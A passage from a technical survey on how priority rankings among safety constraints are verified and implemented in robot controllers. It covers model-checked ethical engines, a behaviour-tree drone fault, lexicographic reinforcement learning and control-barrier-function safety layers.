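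A similar formula covers the robot's own safety. It requires that if the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole, every alternative drops the human in, drops the robot in, or makes the human collide. This rules out many needless sacrifices, but not all. Suppose *a*₁ makes the human collide and drops the robot in, while *a*₂ only makes the human collide. An engine that chose *a*₁ would sacrifice the robot needlessly and still satisfy the formula, because *a*₂ involves a human collision. The filter would choose *a*₂. The formula would detect this mistake if it counted an alternative's harm to the human only when *a*₁ avoids that harm.

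The artificial environment also allowed each action at most one fall and one collision per type of actor. The engine therefore never had to choose between an action that causes three collisions and one that causes a single fall, and the proof does not cover that case.

### Obeying the ranking without preventing the harm

Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not prove that the humans never fall in, because they sometimes do. In some states the hole lies between the robot and a human, so the robot cannot reach the human in a straight line without falling in first.

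The researchers then narrowed the claim. They added signals that recorded when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. With these, AJPF proved that if human 1 is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, human 1 never falls in. The same holds for human 2.

Another model checker, PRISM, calculated that human 1 never falls but human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The robot causes much of this risk through its first move. It cannot tell that the humans are in danger until they move, and by then it has gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. When both humans later approach the hole, it lies between the robot and human 2.

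No step in this sequence breaks the ranking. When the robot makes its first move, it predicts no harm to either human, so distance to the goal decides. By the time human 2 is in danger, no action will help. Like the hospital robot going too fast on a wet floor, this robot creates the bad situation before the ranking has any effect. The engine simulates only one action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect that an action may leave the robot with only unethical choices later.

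The grid is also much cruder than the floor where the e-pucks drove, so 0.71875 is not an estimate for a physical robot. The e-pucks ran the weighted sum rather than the filter. Dennis and colleagues say that suitable weights can reproduce the filter's vetoes, and that the 2014 team chose its weights to do so, but AJPF did not check the weighted-sum program. Dennis and colleagues list running the verified engine on physical robots as further work.

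### Choosing the least bad plan

The same research group verified a ranking of whole plans in ETHAN, a system published in 2016. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how it works for an unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A planner proposes plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people or obeying the rules of the air. ETHAN compares the plans using a policy that ranks these violations. Model checking established that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse.

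*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports that the researchers checked every combination of available plans. In one case, they confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. However, the proof takes the planner's labels as given, so if the planner labels a field as empty when people are standing in it, the aircraft can follow the policy and still land on them.

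An ordering lets an agent choose even when every option is bad. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts ETHAN's approach with the more common one of judging each choice either ethical or unethical. Those two labels don't help an agent choose when every option is unethical. For the same reason, a verifier that can only accept or reject commands may end up triggering an emergency stop. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a more recent method, by Ghosh and Smith, that classes actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and applies model checking to a drone. If the only two actions left are both forbidden, the drone still needs an ordering to choose between them.

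Unlike ETHAN's policy, which can depend on context, the consequence engine's ranking is the same everywhere. Dennis and colleagues expect a fixed ranking to be too simple for robots in homes, where privacy may conflict with a duty to report. The engine also can't make exceptions, because it ranks any harm to a human above every harm to the robot, even though a robot might reasonably come too close to a person briefly to avoid being destroyed. Finally, the engine uses whatever priorities it is given, and its choices are only as good as the simulator that predicts the outcomes. A proof that the code follows the ranking doesn't resolve any of these problems.

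### A drone that stops checking its battery

The consequence engine filters all its options afresh each time it acts. A behaviour tree may remember where it stopped, and this memory can undo a ranking that looks correct on the page. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, published a tree for a drone that surveys an area with a camera. After start-up, a reactive sequence runs three children, beginning again with the first child on every tick:

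1. a battery routine;
2. a routine that lands the drone if it has lost track of its position;
3. the survey.

The battery routine is an ordinary sequence with three steps. It measures the battery and lands the drone if the level is critical, then confirms that the level is not critical, and then flies the drone to the charging station if the level is low. The tree therefore seems to rank landing above recharging, and recharging above the survey.

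An ordinary sequence in this tree has memory. If a step returns Running, the sequence resumes at that step on the next tick and skips the earlier ones, much like the hospital robot's fallback node with memory.

Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the drone's tree in BehaVerify, a tool that translates behaviour trees into input for a model checker called nuXmv. They checked that whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing action is active too. The model checker returned a counterexample. The failure needs two consecutive ticks:

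| | Battery | What the battery routine does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 1 | Low | Measures the battery, passes both checks for a critical level, starts flying to the charging station | The routine returns Running and remembers the flight step |
| Tick 2 | Critical | Resumes at the flight step and skips both checks | The landing action receives no tick, and the drone flies on |

On tick 2 the reactive sequence starts again from its first child, the battery routine, but that routine resumes where it left off. The drone therefore keeps flying until the flight to the charging station succeeds or fails. While the battery is good, the routine finishes on every tick and measures the level again on the next. It stops measuring only when the battery is low, which is when a critical level is most likely to follow. If the drone could have landed on tick 2, continuing to fly is a priority violation.

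Ingrand had model-checked the original tree and proved a property with a similar name, that the drone attempts to land if the battery is critical. He also proved that landing follows within two ticks. His formula applied only when the measuring step had finished and the level was critical. The measuring step does not run on tick 2, so the formula does not apply then. Serbinowska and colleagues explain that he missed the fault because his specification never required the tree to check the battery. Both results can be correct because they concern different formulas.

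Ingrand also ran the tree with random faults in the battery level and reported that the drone landed as expected. A test would expose the missing check only if it made the battery critical during the flight to the charging station. A fault injected during the survey would trigger the landing, so the priority would appear to work.

The rebuilt tree is not an exact copy, because the two tools follow behaviour tree libraries with different rules. Serbinowska and colleagues call it the closest recreation possible. They say the flaw is in the tree itself and that Ingrand's tool could express the missing property. Under Ingrand's own definition, a sequence returns to the running child, which supports their view.

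They credit the discovery to specifications that are easy to write and fast to check, which led them to check more properties. Much of the speed comes from a technique called fastforwarding, which models each tick as one step instead of using a separate step for each node. On a benchmark tree of 263 nodes, one check took 0.11 seconds with the technique and 53 seconds without it. Fastforwarding also makes counterexamples shorter, with one state for each tick.

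In practice, what gets checked depends on how fast the tool is. Rebuilding the drone's behavior tree in BehaVerify let the team check a limit on the drone's height in 87 seconds, while Ingrand's tool timed out at five minutes. Ingrand had completed his own height check, but only after his machine spent about 76 minutes computing the reachable states.

Serbinowska and colleagues also rewrote the tree in a reactive style, storing its progress in variables on the blackboard (the tree's shared memory) instead of in nodes that remember a running child. This cut the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the time for the height check from 87 seconds to 0.48. The height limit is the only property they report checking on the rewritten tree. A reactive design removes the kind of memory that caused the fault, but a verifier would still have to run the battery check on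 the new tree before claiming that the priority holds there.

### A rover in a storm

When a model checker returns a counterexample, either the behavior tree or the formula may be wrong. Biggar and Zamani (2020) give the example of a Mars rover that unfolds solar panels to charge its battery and should fold them when a storm comes. Serbinowska and colleagues checked whether the rover always hibernates successfully when there is a storm. It does not, because low power takes priority over hibernation.

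If the designers rank protection from storms above charging, the tree has its branches in the wrong order. If they rank charging higher, because a rover with a flat battery may never wake up, the tree is correct and the formula is too strong. It should then read

□(storm and power not low → hibernate).

The original formula has no exception for low power, so it implicitly ranks hibernation above charging. Model checking cannot determine which ranking the designers wanted. If power is low during a storm and the rover can charge only with its panels unfolded, the rover is in a conflict state, and someone has to decide which constraint to violate.

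Ingrand checked a related requirement on the same example, that the panels are never out during a storm. It also failed, and he calls this a problem that needs fixing. The fix depends on the model as well as the ranking. If a storm can begin at any moment while the panels are out, every tree that ever unfolds them breaks this requirement, whatever the order of its branches. Requiring the rover to start folding its panels within one tick of a storm beginning would distinguish a slow or misordered tree from one that merely had its panels out when the storm began.

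### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs covers only the situations in its model. BehaVerify assumes that every node returns instantly and that the world changes only between ticks. Ingrand's drone ticks every 100 milliseconds. If the hospital robot used the same interval and drove at 1.5 metres per second, it could travel 15 centimetres before its tree detected someone who stepped out just after the last check. That delay could keep the robot from stopping in time, even if a formula about ticks holds throughout the model.

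The models are also finite. The drone's battery has three levels, and its position in the rebuilt version is a point on a whole-number grid. A check on this grid doesn't cover positions between the points or outside the edges, unless someone argues separately that those positions don't matter.

How freely the surroundings can change in the model affects both proofs and counterexamples. Ingrand's model checker checks every result that an action or condition could return unless the designer provides more information. This makes a proof stronger, because it covers unlikely combinations, but it can also produce counterexamples that could never happen. Too little freedom is more dangerous because it can hide real faults. If a modeller let the battery level change only when the drone measured it, the level would stay "low" throughout the flight to the charging station, and the model checker would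 miss the drone's battery fault.

These proofs do not show that the sensors are right. A model checker tries both answers that "person close?" can return, but does not check whether the camera gives the right one. Dennis and colleagues likewise proved their results for the outcomes the engine predicts for its actions. Each proof therefore needs separate evidence about how often the detector or simulator is wrong, and in which situations.

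The software that runs on the robot also has to behave like the model. AJPF reduces the risk of a mismatch by checking the program directly, and Ingrand reduces it by running the verified model on the drone, although he concedes that his translator may contain bugs. Engineers can also reintroduce a fault if they verify a tree under one library's rules and deploy it under another's. BehaVerify follows the rules of PyTrees, while Ingrand's tool follows those of BehaviorTree.cpp. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, a plain sequence in PyTrees behaves like a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.cpp. An engineer who copied a verified tree from PyTrees to BehaviorTree.cpp by node name would therefore get a sequence that remembers its running child and may skip checks.

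The specification may be incomplete, as it was for the drone. A designer can reduce this risk by writing one formula for each pair of routines in the ranking, instead of relying on the failures that come to mind. The drone's ranking puts landing above recharging and recharging above the survey, which gives three pairs. For landing and recharging, the designer would ask whether the drone lands if its battery becomes critical while it is flying to the charging station.

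## Can a ranking be trained into a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts to increase its total reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it learns its task only from the rewards. Ordinary methods use a single reward, so designers must combine several constraints into it, usually as a weighted sum. Lexicographic reinforcement learning gives each constraint its own reward and ranks the rewards. The hospital robot could lose a point on the first reward for each person it strikes, on the second for each metre it travels outside the zone, and on the third for each minute of delay.

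### Filtering actions by learned values

Many methods learn a value for each action in each state. This value estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes the action. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate value for each objective. Their policy finds the highest first-objective value in the current state and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance *τ*. It then applies the second objective to the remaining actions in the same way, and so on down the ranking. In symbols, the first step keeps

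{*a* ∈ *A* : *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) ≥ max *Q*₁(*s*, *a′*) − *τ*},

where *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the first-objective value of action *a* in state *s*, and the maximum covers all actions *a′* in *A*.

The consequence engine described earlier filters actions similarly, but it gets its scores from a simulator and allows no tolerance. A learned filter needs a tolerance because its values are estimates. If two routes are equally safe, their estimates will still differ slightly. Without a tolerance, the policy would always take the route with the higher safety estimate, and the lower-ranked objectives would never affect the choice.

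Training uses the filter too. When the algorithm updates a lower-ranked value, it can include only later actions that also pass the higher-ranked filters. The robot's estimate of its delay then excludes shortcuts that the safety filter would reject.

Suppose the hospital robot can take a quiet route or a busy corridor. The first-objective value is the estimated probability of finishing without striking anyone, and the second-objective value is a score for punctuality:

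| | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet route | 0.95 | 1 |
| Busy corridor | 0.93 | 10 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the first filter keeps every action with a value of at least 0.90, so both routes remain. The robot then uses the second objective to choose between them and takes the busy corridor, the less safe action. With a tolerance of 0.01, the cut-off is 0.94 and the robot takes the quiet route.

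The robot would still choose the busy corridor if its punctuality score were 1.1 instead of 10, provided the second filter's tolerance were below 0.1. Within the safety tolerance, the lower-ranked objective decides alone, so the robot may give up 2 points of safety for a tiny gain in punctuality. This violates strict priority, but not a ranking relaxed by that tolerance.

### Accumulated losses and wrong estimates

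A tolerance applies to each decision separately, so losses can accumulate over many decisions. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions, each with a safe route and a shortcut that carries a 2% risk of striking someone. At each junction, the safe route has a first-objective value of 1 and the shortcut 0.98, assuming that the robot takes the safe route from then on. Both are within a tolerance of 0.05, so the robot takes the shortcut to save time. It does the same at every junction, and the probability of striking nobody falls to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The total loss of 0.18 is more than three times the tolerance, although no single decision exceeded it.

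Skalse and colleagues bound this effect. In the limit of training, the loss on the first objective is at most *τ*/(1 − *γ*), where *τ* is the tolerance and *γ* is the discount factor, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows a loss of 5. That guarantees nothing if the objective is a probability, which can fall by at most 1. Their example of a robot with two actions shows that the bound cannot be tightened. One action earns *τ* at every step and the other earns nothing. The second action is always within the tolerance, so a policy may choose it forever and lose *τ* + *γτ* + *γ*²*τ* + …, which adds up to *τ*/(1 − *γ*).

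They prove a similar bound for the second objective, but show that none holds for the third without further assumptions. The tolerance on the first objective can admit an action that a strict filter would have removed. If that action does well on the second objective, the policy may choose it, however badly it does on the third. The hospital robot's punctuality therefore has no bound.

Errors in the estimates can reverse the order even without a tolerance. Suppose the true first-objective values are 0.95 and 0.93, but training underestimates the higher value by 0.015 and overestimates the lower by the same amount. The estimates are then 0.935 and 0.945, so the robot ranks the busy corridor as safer. The order reverses because the combined error of 0.03 is larger than the true gap of 0.02.

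Estimation error also restricts the choice of tolerance. Let *e* be the largest error in any estimate and *g* the smallest real difference in safety that the filter should act on. Two equally safe actions can have estimates 2*e* apart, so the tolerance must be at least 2*e* to keep both. An action that is worse by *g* can appear worse by only *g* − 2*e*, so the tolerance must be smaller than that to remove it. Both conditions can hold only if *g* is greater than 4*e*. If *g* is 0.02, every estimate must be accurate to within 0.005. If *g* is a one-in-a-million difference in collision risk, every estimate must be accurate to within one in four million.

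### Prioritised soft Q-decomposition

Robot arms and cars have a continuous range of actions, which a filter cannot check one by one. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous actions. A task's "action indifference space" is the set of actions that come within a tolerance of the best for that task, any of which is good enough. The robot may pursue a lower-ranked task only with actions that lie in the indifference space of every higher-ranked task.

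Let *cᵢ* be 1 if task *i* accepts an action and 0 if it doesn't. For *n* tasks, the combined value of an action is

*Q* = ln *c*₁ + … + ln *c*ₙ₋₁ + *Q*ₙ.

Since ln 1 = 0, an action that is acceptable for every higher-ranked task keeps its value for the lowest-ranked task. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so an action that is unacceptable for even one higher-ranked task is ruled out, however well it serves the lowest-ranked one. The sum gives all ruled-out actions the same value and ignores differences within the tolerance, so it reproduces only a coarser ranking. This is consistent with the earlier result that no single number can represent strict priority.

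Training starts with the highest-ranked task alone, then adds the others in order, each restricted to actions that are nearly optimal for the tasks above it. Training also rewards varied actions on each task, so that the robot finds many nearly optimal ones and has more to choose from on lower-ranked tasks. The method provably converges to the best policy when the set of actions is finite. For continuous actions, it uses a neural-network approximation, which has been tested on simulated robots.

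A verifier should check how the filter behaves when tasks conflict. The published definition compares each action with the best of all actions for that task. If avoiding a person requires leaving the zone, the filter for the first task may keep only swerving and the filter for the second only staying, which leaves no action for the third. Skalse and colleagues compare each action with the best of those that passed the earlier filters, so at least one action always remains. Training each task only on the actions left by higher-ranked tasks has the same effect, provided that each action is compared only with those remaining actions.

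Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that the method can fail when the tasks' values have different scales, and that it relies on a computation-heavy grid search to estimate values for continuous actions.

### Ranking the updates instead of the actions

Policy-gradient methods skip the filter and adjust the network's weights directly to increase the expected reward. In the version by Skalse and colleagues, training raises the first objective until it stops improving and records the level it reached. It then raises the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance of that level. If the first objective falls too far, a penalty on the shortfall grows until the objective recovers. The stages run at the same time, but lower-ranked objectives use smaller steps so that the higher-ranked ones settle first. Each update therefore uses a weighted sum of the objectives,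 with coefficients that change during training.

Qiu and colleagues instead compute a separate direction of improvement *gᵢ* for each objective. They choose the weight update *d* that is closest to the lowest-ranked objective's direction among those that satisfy *gᵢ* · *d* ≥ 0 for every higher-ranked objective. Suppose a network has two weights, with *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 1). Following *g*₂ would undo progress on the first objective, so the method removes the (−1, 0) component and moves along (0, 1). This resembles null-space projection in a robot arm, but it projects changes to the network during training rather than joint movements.

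The condition *gᵢ* · *d* ≥ 0 protects the higher objective only for very small steps. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a larger step in a direction where *gᵢ* · *d* = 0 can still lower the higher objective, because the objective may curve downward along that direction. They therefore require each update to point at least partly towards improving the higher objective.

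In all of these methods, the ranking governs how training changes the network. The finished network maps sensor readings to actions and contains no filter that a verifier could inspect. The projection also protects the expected reward across all situations, so an update can make the robot slightly safer in a thousand corridors but more dangerous in one.

### Proofs and experiments

Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

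1. there are finitely many states and actions;
2. the rewards are bounded;
3. the method discounts later rewards, or every run eventually ends;
4. the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often;
5. the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions.

They call the last condition quite strong, since nobody can generally know the smallest gap in advance. Taken literally, it also excludes ties, so the first filter would leave a single action in every state and the lower objectives would never affect the choice. The argument seems to need only a tolerance below the smallest non-zero gap, which would let tied actions through to the next filter.

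The policy-gradient version has the same guarantees as whichever ordinary algorithm it builds on. One variant converges to a local optimum, so no similar policy ranks higher, but a very different one might. Another converges to within some error of the best policy overall, and this error shrinks to zero as the width of its two-layer networks goes to infinity. These guarantees don't cover how good a particular network will be after a given amount of training, or whether it will behave safely during training.

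The researchers compared three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones, which maximise reward subject to a limit on cost. They ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments. In the first, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. All the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies, and the value-based one earned the most reward among the safer algorithms. In the second, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes move it off course 10% of the time. The value-based algorithm was the safest there but never earned any reward. The two lexicographic policy-gradient algorithms earned the most reward, at a similar level of safety to two of the constrained algorithms.

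The third environment was a busy road junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithm improves the second objective when the first is too hard. For a verifier it is a warning, because the training procedure ranked avoiding collisions first but produced a driver that improved only at reaching its destination.

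### Thresholds, budgets and memory

An older method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (Gábor and colleagues, 1998), fails on some simple problems. It caps the value of each higher-ranked objective at a threshold, so exceeding the threshold brings no further benefit. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies a version to self-driving cars and warns that it suits only problems where small local imperfections in the policy don't matter.

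Tercan and Prabhu studied mazes where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal is two moves away across a bad tile, or four moves away around it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first move is then worth 0.9 on the direct route and 0.9³, or about 0.73, on the detour. With a threshold of 1, both values fall short, so the robot chooses by the first objective alone and crosses the bad tile. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has a value of 1, so the first objective doesn't favor moves toward the goal and the robot may never reach it.

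Using a tolerance instead of a threshold doesn't solve the problem. The tolerance must be at least 0.171 to admit the detour, but the filter then also admits standing still for one step, which has a value of 0.81, 0.09 below the best. Neither action touches a bad tile, so they score equally on the second objective. The robot may therefore wait forever, which is another case of small losses accumulating.

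Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found that the algorithm can fail when the robot receives rewards for the top objective during a task, because the algorithm doesn't account for rewards already received. Suppose the hospital allows 5 metres outside the zone per delivery. After 4 metres, the robot has 1 metre left, but its value estimate covers only future travel, so it behaves as though it still had all 5. Including the distance already travelled outside the zone in the robot's state would fix this example.

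Tercan and Prabhu replaced the method with a policy-gradient algorithm that uses their projection. They trained it from ten random starting points on each of two mazes. Seven of the ten runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 trials on the maze where the top objective was to avoid bad tiles, and four did on the maze where it was to reach the goal. The failed runs had the same ranking, code and maze as the successful ones, so a verifier could not use a record of the training procedure to decide which policies to trust.

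The budget example also bears on when designers need ranked rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues start from four standard axioms about preferences between gambles. One of them, continuity, holds that if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. Let *p* be a punctual delivery, *q* a late one, and *r* a delivery that strikes someone. Continuity then implies that a late delivery is exactly as good as a punctual one that carries some probability, perhaps one in a billion, of striking someone. A designer who accepts this can use a single reward. If the designer rejects every such probability but accepts the other three axioms, a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954 implies that only a ranked list of rewards can represent those preferences.

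Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness so that the robot can sum rewards step by step. The axiom requires that past events never change the preference between two possible futures. A limit of 5 metres per delivery breaks it, because whether another 2 metres is acceptable depends on how far the robot has already gone. Designers therefore can't assume that ranked rewards will express such a budget unless they redefine the events to record how much of it the robot has used.

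### Training data without conflicts

A hospital may not want a robot to learn by trial and error among patients, so engineers can train it on a fixed set of recordings. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ranked objectives. It trains one network in phases, first to reduce the most important cost, then the next, and finally to increase reward while penalising the costs. It also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings.

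In a driving simulator, the researchers trained one policy to prioritize avoiding crashes over avoiding speeding, and another to do the reverse. In both cases, the higher-ranked cost fell first, the other followed, and reward rose last. They take this as confirmation that training follows the chosen order. However, both policies ended up within their limits on both costs, so the curves show the order in which training reduced the costs, but not which constraint each policy would violate if it couldn't satisfy both. To find out, the researchers would have to put both trained policies in the same state where the constraints conflict and compare which constraint each policy violates.

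They also tested a version with one safety cost on 12 simulated tasks, averaging each result over 250 runs. The average cost stayed within the limit on all 12. But this method treats every average below the limit as equally safe, so it applies a tolerance rather than strict priority. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 0.97 at 69% of the permitted cost. A competing method, LSPC-O, earned the same reward at 10%, so its policy would rank higher under strict priority.

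Yang and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most an error term that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error term takes four times as many recordings. The proof assumes that the recordings cover everything the trained policy does, meaning that for some finite *C*, no combination of state and action is more than *C* times as frequent under the new policy as in the data. If the robot can meet a conflict that never appears in the recordings, no such *C* exists and the bound doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage may be hard to check in practice.

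Suppose the hospital records 10,000 deliveries with no conflict states. Two policies with opposite rankings can then get the same score on every objective, so the ranking in the training procedure can't distinguish between them. The robot's behaviour in its first real conflict depends on how the network generalises, which may vary with its random starting weights.

A few conflicts in the training data may not be enough to teach a policy the priority order. If one delivery in 10,000 contains a conflict, a policy that resolves every conflict by striking a person strikes 0.0001 people per delivery on average. That policy would satisfy a limit of 0.001 strikes per delivery, even though it gets the order wrong in every conflict. Engineers can address this by adding simulated conflicts to the training data and scoring them separately, so that uneventful deliveries don't lower the average.

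### What separate values leave open to examination

Rietz and colleagues argue that learning each task separately makes the resulting behaviour easier to interpret, because engineers can examine each task's values and the actions it accepts. Suppose the hospital robot takes the busy corridor and hits someone. If it recorded first-objective values of 0.95 for the quiet route and 0.93 for the corridor, the tolerance allowed the riskier action. If it recorded 0.93 for the quiet route and 0.96 for the corridor, but the quiet route was safer, the estimates were wrong. If it recorded 0.95 for the quiet route and 0.60 for the corridor, the filter is faulty or a later stage changed the command. Each cause needs a different repair, and engineers could not tell them apart using a single network that outputs only a steering command.

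The filter is also ordinary code, so engineers could check it exhaustively for a finite set of actions, as Dennis and colleagues did with the consequence engine. That check would not show that the values are accurate, because they come from neural networks that are as hard to interpret as any others. If a network's training data included no one in a white coat, it may assign the corridor a value of 0.99, and the filter will then apply its rule correctly but rank the two routes using a wrong value.

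## Can a ranking be built into the last layer of a neural controller?

If the ranking is used only in training, the finished network has no part that a verifier can check against it. Engineers can instead pass the network's proposed command through a safety layer, a final stage that changes the command if it would break a constraint. The layer is a fixed calculation, so a proof about it can hold for every command the network might propose. Many safety layers use control barrier functions, which turn a limit on the robot's state into a limit on its current command.

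### Control barrier functions

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe safety by a function *h* of the robot's state, which is negative in unsafe states and zero or more in safe ones. Every command must then satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The closer the robot is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach it.

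Suppose the hospital robot must stay half a metre from people, and someone is standing straight ahead. Let *h* be the distance to that person minus 0.5, let *u* be the robot's forward speed, and let *α*(*h*) = *h*. Driving forward shrinks the distance at speed *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ *h*. At 2.5 metres the robot may drive at 2 metres per second, at 1 metre it may drive at 0.5, and at half a metre it must stop. If the robot is closer than that, *h* is negative and it must back away.

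Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays in the safe set if its commands always meet this condition and don't change too abruptly from one state to the next. The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is correct. Some earlier versions of the condition required *h* never to decrease, which would stop the robot from approaching anyone, even from the far end of a ward.

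For many robots, the command *u* enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition takes the form *Au* ≥ *c*, where *A* and *c* depend on the current state. If the command has two components, the permitted commands are those on one side of a line. An acceleration command does not immediately change how fast the distance shrinks, so designers use a higher-order version of the condition that also accounts for speed.

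### Conflicts and slack

The usual safety layer finds the command nearest to the network's proposal that satisfies all the inequalities. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) describes this as a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The program treats all constraints alike and has no solution if no command satisfies them all. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can happen when safety constraints conflict with each other or with the limits of the motors.

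Suppose the robot needs a speed of at least 2 to deliver on time, but a higher-ranked constraint limits it to 1 because someone is ahead. No speed *u* satisfies both *u* ≥ 2 and *u* ≤ 1, so the layer returns no command.

Designers often avoid this by adding slack, an amount by which the program may miss a constraint in return for a penalty. Ames and colleagues add slack to the performance goal but not to safety, which ranks safety first. Adding slack to every constraint turns the program back into a weighted sum. If the squared slacks have equal weights and the network's proposal is ignored, the program returns a speed of 1.5, which breaks both constraints. Raising the weight on the higher-ranked constraint to 100 lowers the speed to about 1.01, but no finite weight completely removes the violation of that constraint.

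Adding slack only to the lower-ranked constraint protects the higher one, but the program still trades the slack penalty against distance from the network's proposal. If the network proposes a speed of 0, and squared slack has a quarter of the weight of squared distance from the proposal, the program returns 0.4. A speed of 1 was available, so the robot moves more slowly than the conflict requires.

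*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) tested two relaxation methods on a four-legged robot. The higher-ranked constraint kept the robot out of a region of heavy boxes. The lower-ranked one covered an area of artificial turf with a lighter box in the middle, and the robot's planned path crossed that area. With the first method, ordinary slack, the robot reached its goal but hit the lighter box. It avoided the box with the second method, which penalised the difference between a command's effect on the lower-ranked constraint and the effect of the command that would satisfy that constraint alone. The behaviour was sensitive to the weights, so the researchers chose them by simulating random samples. Weights that were too large took the simulated robot so far from its path that it struggled to return.

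Lee and colleagues found that, with more than two constraints, a single program with several slacks could improve a lower-ranked constraint by worsening a higher-ranked one. They therefore propose solving a series of programs in order of priority, fixing each slack before solving the next program, much like hierarchical quadratic programming. They state that this strictly maintains the hierarchy. However, each program still balances its new slack against closeness to the desired command, so it can relax a lower-ranked constraint more than necessary, as in the example with a speed of 0.4. A strict version would minimise the slack first and use closeness only to break ties.

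*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also relaxes driving rules step by step according to their priority. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) tests upper limits on the slack of a robot arm's lower-ranked constraints. In its comparison, the arm touched higher-priority obstacles under an unranked controller, but only lower-priority ones under the ranked controller. An upper limit on slack restricts how far a constraint can be relaxed, but if a conflict requires more slack than the limit allows, the program again has no solution.

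### Correcting for one constraint at a time

PoSafeNet, the system that Wong and colleagues published in early 2026, does not solve for all the constraints together. It corrects the network's command for one constraint at a time, from the lowest-ranked to the highest. If a command *u* breaks *Au* ≥ *c*, the layer moves it to the nearest command that satisfies the inequality:

Π(*u*) = *u* + max(0, *c* − *Au*) *A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖².

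If *u* already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the command doesn't change. Because the layer uses a formula, it needs no solver and returns a command even when the constraints conflict.

In the earlier example, suppose the network proposes a speed of 0. The correction for the lower-ranked constraint *u* ≥ 2 raises it to 2, and the correction for the higher-ranked constraint *u* ≤ 1 then lowers it to 1. The robot satisfies the higher-ranked constraint and comes as close as it can to satisfying the other. If the corrections are applied in the reverse order, the first changes nothing because 0 already satisfies *u* ≤ 1. The second raises the speed to 2, which breaks the higher-ranked constraint.

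The constraint applied last always holds for the layer's output, because no later correction can undo it. A verifier can confirm this from the formula without knowing the network's weights or training data, which none of the training methods described earlier allow. The formula requires *A* to be non-zero, because otherwise the present command has no effect on the constraint and no correction can help.

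### Several valid orders

A designer may leave some constraints unranked, but the layer still has to correct for them in some order. Mwafise's *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* defines a linear extension as a complete order that agrees with a partial one. If a car's designer ranks avoiding collisions above both lane boundaries, but neither boundary above the other, there are two linear extensions. The layer can correct for either boundary first, then the other, and then collisions.

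PoSafeNet's network has several outputs, called heads. Each head computes its own command and corrects it for the constraints in one of the valid orders. Three unranked constraints have 6 valid orders, and ten have 3,628,800, so Wong and colleagues use only a few orders. They report little benefit from adding more.

The finished controller either runs a single head ("hard selection") or takes a weighted average of the heads' commands. In the paper's introduction, this choice depends on what the robot observes, but the equations use the same weights in every situation. A controller with hard selection therefore appears to apply the same order everywhere.

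Averaging preserves a constraint that every head satisfies, because the average of commands on one side of a line is also on that side. But averaging can violate constraints when each head satisfies a different one. Suppose *u* ≥ 2 and *u* ≤ 1 were unranked. One head would return 1 and the other 2, so each would satisfy one constraint, but their average, 1.5, would violate both.

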